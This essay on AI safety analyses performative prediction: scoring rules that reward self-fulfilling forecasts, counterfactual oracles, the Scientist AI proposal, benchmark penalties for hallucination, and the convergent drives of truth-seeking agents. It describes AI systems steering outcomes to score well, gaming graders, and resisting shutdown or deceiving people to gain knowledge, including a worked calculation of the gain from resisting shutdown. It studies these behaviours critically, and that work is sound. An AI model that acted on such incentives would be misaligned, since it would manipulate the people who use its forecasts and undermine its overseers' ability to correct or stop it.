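The honest forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. However, the forecast with the best expected Brier score is 1, because announcing that a run is certain would make it 94.6% likely. The AI's expected penalty would then be 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecast of 0.1.

### Can a better scoring rule restore honesty?

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation when there are two possible outcomes. He also constructed a class of rules that discourage it, in a model that includes audits. Oesterheld and colleagues asked what scoring rules could achieve in general, and proved four main results:

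- For any strictly proper rule, and any forecast that gives every outcome some chance, there is a situation in which that forecast is the only honest one and another scores better. This can happen even when the chances always move by less than the forecast does.
- Suppose the scoring rule is smooth and the way people react comes at random from a suitably smooth range of possibilities. Then, with probability 1, no forecast that gives every outcome some chance is both honest and best.
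- If there are only two outcomes, and a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect them, some proper rule keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as you like.
- If there are three outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee this. Some error remains possible, and for weak influence it grows at least in proportion to the influence.

The positive result for two outcomes is hard to use. As the permitted error shrinks, the rule has to penalize mistakes near some probabilities exponentially more than mistakes near others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. An AI trained this way might predict badly where the penalties are small.

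When a forecast has less influence on the outcome, the forecast with the best ordinary Brier score is less inaccurate. If the chance that the bus service survives is 0.42 + 0.3x, where x is the forecast, the honest forecast is 0.6, while the best-scoring one is 0.675 and creates a chance of about 0.62. Oesterheld and colleagues computed the best-scoring forecasts for 948 randomly generated situations with five outcomes. The average straight-line distance between the forecast and the probabilities it created was 0.1.

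### Which kinds of training reward steering?

The effect of rewarding accuracy depends largely on how training uses the scores. Suppose the AI currently gives the bus service a probability of 0.6, which creates a chance of 0.56. One training process treats the outcomes of many such cases as given and finds the forecast that would have fitted them best, which is 0.56. Publishing 0.56 creates a chance of 0.536, and further rounds bring the forecast down towards the honest 0.5. Another process also tries 0.7 and keeps whichever forecast scores better in live use. The expected penalty is 0.248 at 0.6 and 0.242 at 0.7, so this process moves the forecast towards 1.

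Oesterheld and colleagues prove that methods of the first kind settle on honest forecasts under suitable conditions. These methods don't reward an AI for preferring one honest forecast to another, but the choice can still matter a great deal. In the bank example, repeated retraining from a forecast of 0.5 leads to 0.1, while starting from 0.7 leads to 0.9, so the bank could fail because of where training started.

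Training on a fixed set of past data does not reward a model for changing the world to fit its forecasts, because no forecast can change what has already happened. Most language models begin with this kind of training, learning to predict existing text under the strictly proper logarithmic score. But the incentive can arise later if a company releases several versions of a model and keeps the one whose published forecasts came true most often. This selects for forecasts that influence events as well as forecasts that predict them well.

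Stuart Armstrong proposed scoring an oracle only on answers that nobody saw. In Armstrong and O'Rorke's *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), a mechanism occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and training uses only those occasions. This produces a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses causal diagrams to explain why this works. The answer can still affect the real world, but the score depends only on a world in which nobody reads the answer, so the oracle can't raise its score by influencing the real world.

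Armstrong and O'Rorke trained such an oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When they published a forecast, the company's profit became the sum of 60% of the forecast and 70% of what the profit would otherwise have been. If a company would have earned 10 million without a forecast, a perfect counterfactual oracle predicts 10 million, and publishing this raises the profit to 7 + 6 = 13 million. Only a forecast of 17.5 million would come true once published. The oracle has no incentive to manipulate investors, but its answers mislead anyone who takes them as predictions of actual profits.

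Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions because someone who reads an answer is not in a world where nobody reads it, and knew this when asking. The objection is strong for questions about profits but weaker for warnings. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes, people who ask about future risks want predictions that help them prevent the harms described. A prediction of what would happen without the warning suits that purpose.

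| Training set-up | What earns a good score | Does steering pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed past data | Fitting events that have already happened | No |
| Answers nobody saw | Fitting the world as it is without the answer | No |
| Live use, with outcomes treated as given | Fitting the outcomes of the last forecasts | No, but forecasts still have effects |
| Live use, keeping whatever scores best | Accuracy, and outcomes that are easy to predict | Yes |

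### Setting forecasters against each other

People often want forecasts for several options but can check only the forecast for the one they choose. Suppose a charity asks an AI how likely a clinic and a school are to succeed, funds the one with the higher forecast, and scores the AI only on that project. The clinic's actual chance is 50% and the school's is 10%. An honest forecast has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25 for the clinic and 0.09 for the school, so the AI does better if the charity funds the school. It can get that result by reporting a 5% chance for the clinic, and the false forecast won't be tested because the clinic won't be funded.

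Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a zero-sum competition between at least two predictors, where one can gain only what the others lose. With two AIs, each one's score could be its rival's penalty minus its own. The part of the penalty that comes from an unpredictable outcome is the same for both on average, so it cancels, leaving the rival's squared gap from the true chance minus the AI's own. An honest AI that knows the chances has no gap, so its average score can't be below zero whichever project the charity picks, and its rival's can't be above zero. If the charity always acts on the higher of the two forecasts for each project, it uses the honest AI's 50% for the clinic instead of the liar's 5%. It then funds the clinic, and the liar's average score is negative.

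The same scoring helps with the bus service if passengers respond to the average of two forecasts. When both AIs announce 1, either can win by switching to 0.8. The chance then becomes 0.74, which is 0.06 away from its own forecast and 0.26 away from its rival's. Both announcing 0.5 is the only case in which neither AI can gain by changing its forecast.

Hudson proves that predictors in such a competition have no incentive to influence which action a decision maker takes, and that only zero-sum competition makes this possible. In practice, a rival with the same blind spots as a predictor would be a poor check on it. The theorem covers only incentives created by the score, so it doesn't rule out cooperation between two AIs that have acquired other goals.

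### Results from trained models

Most of these theorems describe a forecaster that knows how people will react and always finds the best-scoring answer. A real model may never discover that steering improves its score, or may learn to steer even if its training didn't reward steering. Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations don't show whether a trained model would learn to steer, because they calculated the best forecasts mathematically and didn't train a model to find them.

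Hudson trained models in a toy environment, and those with a zero-sum objective didn't learn to steer outcomes with their predictions, even where the environment encouraged it. When a model had already learned to steer, zero-sum training removed the behavior faster and more thoroughly than just removing the incentive. This suggests that a model can keep steering for some time after steering is no longer rewarded, so developers would need to look at its past training as well as its current reward.

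*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests a test for more general models. Researchers would tell a model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask it which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. A bias towards simple experiments would be a warning sign, because their results are easier to predict. The proposal is not evidence that models have this bias, and a model might also name simple experiments because people often run them.

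### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a non-agentic AI called Scientist AI. It would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. People could use it for research, including research on how to build more capable AI safely. It could also check other AI systems' proposed actions and block the dangerous ones. The safeguards in the original proposal include a training objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the world and a restriction to counterfactual questions.

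In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build the system. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* puts LawZero's initial philanthropic funding at $40 million. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) hold that agency depends on intelligence, goals and the means to act. They describe the general strategy as increasing intelligence while limiting the other two.

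The most detailed account comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It has four main safeguards:

1. The training data separate facts from claims. If a flat-earth society says that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the data record that the society said so. Whether it is true is a further question, to which the predictor assigns a probability. This should help it to explain what people say without imitating their goals.
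2. Training aims at the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would reach from a fixed set of data. Developers may not reward a predictor, or choose between versions, because of what its answers would bring about. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its answers.
3. The predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes a long-running plan harder to carry out.
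4. Separate code decides what to publish. It looks for a forecast that will still be right once people have read it, such as 0.5 for the bus service. It withholds an answer if publishing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too far.

The second safeguard puts Scientist AI closer to the evidentialists than to consequentialists who want to promote accuracy. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That can be right only if "accuracy" means closeness to what the data support. If it meant how well published forecasts turned out, the false certainty about the bus service would count as an improvement.

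Some questions have several self-fulfilling answers, as in the bank example. The publishing code may then choose among them by a written rule that people can audit, such as choosing the answer with the lowest predicted harm. It would presumably publish 0.1 rather than 0.9, which is sensible but does steer the world. Bengio and colleagues accept this because the choice is made openly. Heitzig would rather leave the oracle nothing to choose. It would instead report the smallest set consisting of exactly the probabilities that could result from people acting on all or part of that set.

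Heitzig proves that such a set always exists. The answer can also be a simpler range, from the chance if the oracle gives no forecast to the forecast that repeated questioning would reach. This works if raising a single published forecast never lowers the chance, and if publishing a range never produces a chance outside those that publishing its individual values would produce. If the bus service had a 0.3 chance of surviving when no forecast was published, the oracle would report "between 0.3 and 0.5". The rule leaves no room for manipulation, but the answers can be wide, and a range that starts on one side of a tipping point can omit self-fulfilling answers on the other.

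### How strong is the safety case?

Bengio and colleagues' main theorem concerns dangerous predictors, meaning those whose published answers would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit despite the checks. They sort all possible predictors into bands according to how far each is from the training target. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictors are random, and let C be the most by which training multiplies that share. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most

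C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The theorem requires that C be finite and that training never reach a kind of predictor that had no chance of occurring at the start. The proof takes only a few lines, but showing that C and R are small is hard, and nobody can calculate either directly.

For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Suppose a chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approved 100 of its replies to each of them. If each of these 10,000 errors had an independent 1% chance of happening, the chance that all of them would happen is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the probability is so small almost entirely because the example treats the errors as independent. A single blind spot, such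 as a failure to recognise one subtle kind of manipulation, could produce all 10,000 errors together.

For C, they argue that there is no reason for training to favour dangerous predictors if it never rewards the consequences of an answer. They also prove that their ideal target treats two possible futures alike if the futures differ only in ways that are interchangeable under its starting assumptions. One of their own examples shows the limits of this symmetry. In it, a point moves left or right along a line, and published forecasts affect its direction. The symmetry rules out forecasts that steer the point from both sides towards a place on the right, but not ones that steer it towards the centre.

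The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, interactions between several predictors, or AI agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero says its research is now moving towards such agents.

Outside assessments have mostly been cautious rather than hostile. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the proposal as a bet that developers can turn growing capability into better explanations instead of more agency. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as a useful component but calls for independent verification and operational controls around it. The University of Sydney's *Is it possible to build an honest AI* (2025) asks how such a system would control other AIs that might be causing harm, and points out that large technology companies hold most of the data it would need. The 2026 design makes the need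 for data more pressing because the predictor is not supposed to start from an existing language model, which would already have learned to imitate people.

So far, the published progress is mainly theoretical. Bengio and colleagues specify what labelling facts and claims must achieve, but they don't give a finished method, and they leave the main assumptions for experiments to test. One experiment they suggest is to train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it, because the search could miss dangerous predictors that are rare but still common enough to be unsafe.

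## Does an AI that maximises truth have the problems of other optimisers?

The designers of Scientist AI don't want training to reward a predictor for the effects of its answers. Most language models are trained more crudely. After the initial training on text, a grader marks their answers to questions, and training reinforces whatever earns good marks. Developers then compare the finished models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. The marks are used as a proxy for truth, and according to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

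### Why guessing pays

Many benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability c of being right, answering scores c points on average and declining scores 0, so answering is better even when c is 0.01. In the notation used earlier for belief, W, the penalty for a falsehood, is 0 on such a benchmark, so the threshold W/(R + W) is also 0.

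Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, think this is a large part of why models still hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods, after training that should have stopped it. When they asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth uses a rating scale on which "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer with invented details.

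Their remedy is to state a confidence level t in the instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. A wrong answer costs 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3) and 9 points at t = 0.9. Kalai and colleagues want the established benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a few special tests for hallucination can't outweigh many tests that reward guessing. They also want the penalty stated openly. If it is hidden, a cautious model does better under some penalties and a bold one under others, but a model that knows the penalty can adjust to it.

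Falsehoods can come from initial training as well as from grading. This training rewards honest probabilities, but a model that has them can still produce falsehoods when it has to write something. If it has no information about someone's birthday, its honest probability for each date is about 1/365, so a date it picks at random will almost certainly be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on such errors for facts that follow no pattern. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model with accurate credences therefore still needs a rule for when to assert something and when to withhold an answer.

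### Rewarding honest confidence

Another remedy lets the model answer every question but makes it state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gave a model 1 point for a right answer and subtracted a Brier penalty for its stated confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

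The last term is zero when q = p, so the model scores highest by stating its confidence honestly. Since p² grows with p, it should also give the answer most likely to be right. A guess with a 20% chance of being right still earns 0.04, but only if the model states its confidence as 20%.

Some strictly proper scores would ruin this scheme. With a logarithmic penalty, the expected reward for an honest answer is

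p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is about −0.19 when p = 0.5. An answer that is certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of 0, earns exactly 0. The model would therefore do better to give a deliberately wrong answer whenever its best one had less than about a 65% chance of being right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier score prevents this because its penalty has an upper limit. A right answer is worth 1 point, and the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

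Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so high confidence was often unwarranted. They tested the model on similar questions and on six other sets. Calibration error, in the table below, is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

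| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond initial training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the similar questions, the Brier penalty removed nearly all the miscalibration and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the other sets, rewarding only right answers worsened the model's calibration. The Brier penalty more than halved the resulting calibration error, but the remaining gap of 0.21 is still large. The model was also far smaller than leading models, which may respond differently.

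### How often do leading models guess now?

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a benchmark that does penalise errors, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which asks factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so R and W are equal and the threshold for answering is 0.5. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none.

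In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put this rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Progress hasn't been steady. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, and the November figures are somewhat higher.

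A low rate doesn't prove that a model can answer many questions correctly. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined nearly every question it couldn't answer. Caution can also offset fewer correct answers in the net score. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra 63%, but their net scores were 42 and 43 because Argon made far fewer errors.

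The October figures show how much the scores depend on the penalty. The percentages of right and wrong answers below are calculated from the published rates and net scores, with some rounding. The last four columns show the scores these percentages would give under different penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | **65** | 48 | 14 | −88 |
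| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4% | 58 | **54** | **46** | 22 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 48 | 46 | 42 | **30** |

Each of the three models ranks first under some penalty, so "the most truthful model" has no meaning until someone decides how bad errors are, just as the veritist has to choose R and W. The last column doesn't predict how Opus 5.5 would do on a test with a penalty of 9, because it might answer fewer questions under that penalty.

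### Easy truths

A reward for the total number of truths favours easy ones when an AI can choose what to assert or investigate, as a model taking a benchmark can't. With a reward of R = 1 for a true claim and a penalty of W = 3 for a false one, a claim that is 99.9% certain has an expected value of 0.999 − 0.003 = 0.996. An 80% certain claim about a hard question has an expected value of only 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. An AI rewarded this way could score well by filling a scientific report with dates, definitions and simple sums.

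Memorising phone books is a poor use of a person's time, but a machine can produce a million correct sums with little computation. Developers could weight truths by importance, but they would then need a grader for importance, and the system could learn to score well with that grader without finding important truths.

Benchmarks have a milder form of the problem. As models improve, easy questions raise every model's score and no longer distinguish good models from better ones. Artificial Analysis removed such questions for version 1.1 of its test, and most models' net scores fell although the models hadn't changed. But it found little sign that developers had tuned their models to its published questions. Across 86 models, scores on the published and unpublished questions differed by 0.2 points on average.

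### Truth as a final goal

Better measures can fix some of these faults. Suppose, though, that the measure is perfect and that an AI's final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake, is to know as many important truths as possible. Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argue that capable agents with almost any final goal would share certain subgoals, because the same few things are useful for nearly everything. Their reasoning carries over to truth easily:

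- *Resources.* More computers, energy and laboratories make more discoveries possible. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to settle a mathematical conjecture.
- *Interruption.* An AI that people have switched off learns nothing more, and one that they have retrained may stop looking for truth. It therefore has a reason to prevent both.
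- *Deception.* A goal of knowing the truth isn't a goal of telling it. If people would stop a dangerous experiment, hiding the experiment from them would lead to more knowledge.

Changing the goal to true beliefs for everyone would give the AI a reason to be honest most of the time. It would still tell a lie that led to enough true beliefs. Firth's grant case involves the same trade-off, but here the AI would be choosing which falsehoods other people believe.

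Konek and Levinstein could condemn reading your sister's diary to learn what it says because they left the choice of actions to practical rationality, where privacy and kindness also count. An AI whose only final goal is truth would not value privacy or kindness for their own sake, so it could not weigh them in this way against what it would learn from the diary. The trade-offs that philosophers discuss are mostly harmless because the people in them also care about things other than truth.

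Laurent Orseau's mathematical model of this kind of goal, the "knowledge-seeking agent" (2011), receives no reward from a teacher and acts to learn as much as it can about its environment. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Orseau compare it with an agent that seeks correct predictions, in a world where each can enter a "delusion box" and choose its own inputs. The prediction-seeker has a reason to enter, since inputs that it controls are easy to predict. Those inputs would teach the knowledge-seeker nothing about the world, so it has no reason to enter and avoids the bus forecaster's fault. A later version, by Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter (2013), also ignores random noise and avoids traps from which it could never escape. Avoiding traps helps it explore, but being switched off for good is presumably such a trap, so it would have a reason to avoid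 that too. These agents are idealised, with unlimited computing power, and nothing in their goal protects anyone else.

### Would a truth-seeking AI spare us?

Elon Musk, whose company develops the chatbot Grok, has argued since 2023 that a truth-seeking AI would be safe. Emma Roth, in *Elon Musk claims to be working on ‘TruthGPT’*, reported his reasoning that an AI that cares about understanding the universe is unlikely to wipe out humans "because we are an interesting part of the universe". Fortune (2023) quoted him that July as saying that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". Marcus, in *Musk, Grok, and “rigorous adherence to truth”*, quotes his stronger claim that such adherence is "the only way" to build safe AI, and replies that Musk should hold himself to the same standard, which criticises Musk but doesn't address the claim.

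Musk's latest version, from an event for Tesla owners in Texas on 10 October 2026, is more guarded. The Chinese news site Phoenix reported it in *马斯克：AI正被“枪指着头”逼着回答问题 未来可能报复人类* (2026). Musk called the pursuit of truth the first value to give a superintelligent system. He warned that making an AI accept falsehoods, or principles that contradict each other, could lead it to unsound conclusions or leave it stuck. He still thought a good outcome was most likely, but said that nobody should take the safety of such a system for granted.

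The October argument is mainly about what an AI should believe, and much of it is sensible. An AI trained to assert things that contradict its evidence is learning to misreport, and one with false beliefs about medicine could poison people while trying to cure them. But accurate beliefs are useful for any purpose, including harmful ones. An AI that knows how people will react to a lie can deceive them more effectively.

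An AI that found humans interesting would have a reason to protect us, because destroying something before studying it loses information. But that reason weakens as the AI learns more about us, and it doesn't require the AI to leave anyone free or happy. Biologists, for example, keep the mice they study in cages. A curious AI might also start a financial panic to see how people react. Its curiosity doesn't guarantee our safety, because we would be safe only if it learned more by leaving us alone than by experimenting on us or using our land and energy for something else.

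Musk sometimes names other values besides truth. According to Quotewise, a site that collects quotations, he has said that an AI which cares about truth, curiosity and beauty "will care about us". Adding beauty has the same limitation as adding understanding to truth in epistemology. It gives the AI more goods to trade against one another, but human welfare still isn't one of them.

### What trained models pursue

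Developers don't train leading models simply to know as much as possible, so the evidence about such a goal is indirect. Some comes from small agents rewarded for curiosity. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues used surprise as a stand-in for learning and rewarded agents for meeting things they couldn't predict. This made the agents explore mazes and video games without any other reward. But when the researchers added a television that the agent could switch to a random channel, the agent, which was pursuing surprise, learned its way around the maze much more slowly.

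Language models show a similar gap between truth and a grader's approval. In the same October remarks, Musk described records of Grok's training in which the grader marked right answers as wrong. The model then tried different answers to find one that would pass, and Musk compared its written reasoning to that of a person answering at gunpoint. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. These are one developer's account and one reviewer's impression, not controlled experiments, but they fit what the arithmetic of rewards predicts.

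A company that set out to build a truth-seeking AI might build an approval-seeking one instead. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument would still be relevant, because resources and freedom from interruption also help with winning approval. Unlike an AI that really valued truth, an approval-seeker would also have a reason to tamper with the grader.

### Judging beliefs and choosing actions

The argument about subgoals doesn't apply to everything that people evaluate by its accuracy. A weather service can give its forecasting program a Brier score every day, and this alone won't make the program try to take over more computers. A scoring rule ranks forecasts, and it is used to choose actions only if someone builds a system that acts to increase accuracy.

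Accuracy-first epistemologists refuse to take this step, and Berker asked for a principled reason for such restrictions. An engineer deciding what to build doesn't need one and can impose a restriction simply because it is safer.

Even a system that does promote truth need not be dangerous in every case, because the strength of its reasons for drastic action depends on how much more truth it could gain. Suppose an AI has learned 100 truths a day for ten days, values each equally, and faces shutdown tonight. Resisting would give it a 10% chance of preventing the shutdown and running for 1,000 days in all. If it does nothing, it ends with 1,000 truths. If it resists, it can expect to gain another 0.1 × 99,000 = 9,900, and it loses nothing if it fails.

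A bounded goal can remove the incentive to resist. If truths beyond the first 1,000 had no value, the AI would gain nothing by resisting once it had 1,000. But the AI has to be able to reach that limit by permitted means. Bostrom notes that an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips can never be completely sure it has counted correctly, so it may keep acquiring resources to check. An AI with a goal of 1,000 true beliefs would have the same reason to keep testing them. Its designers could let it stop at 99% confidence, as a reliabilist accepts a process that is good enough. But this would also permit a drastic plan that reached 99%, unless something else ruled it out.

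Designers could instead limit how the AI pursues truth. A penalty of 10,000 truths for resisting shutdown would outweigh the expected gain of 9,900. But if the AI could run for 2,000 days, the expected gain would be 19,900 and the penalty would be too small. The fixed penalty for ignoring evidence failed in the same way when the summerhouse held enough children. An absolute ban doesn't have this weakness, but someone has to define what it forbids. A ban on false statements would still allow an AI to mislead people by leaving things out, and an AI searching for the plan that yields the most knowledge will tend to find harmful plans that the ban doesn't cover.

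Restricted scoring, as in the plans for Scientist AI, goes further by removing all reward for results. A predictor trained this way gains no reward by acquiring computers or staying switched on, though it could still learn to pursue something that its training didn't reward.

Like a theory that judges only credences, such scoring gives no reason to look for evidence. This is an advantage in an AI, because a predictor scored this way has no reason to seize a telescope to learn more. But someone still has to decide which experiments to run. If people give that job to an agent that uses the predictor's answers, the agent will need its own goals, and the questions about limits and permitted means will apply to it.
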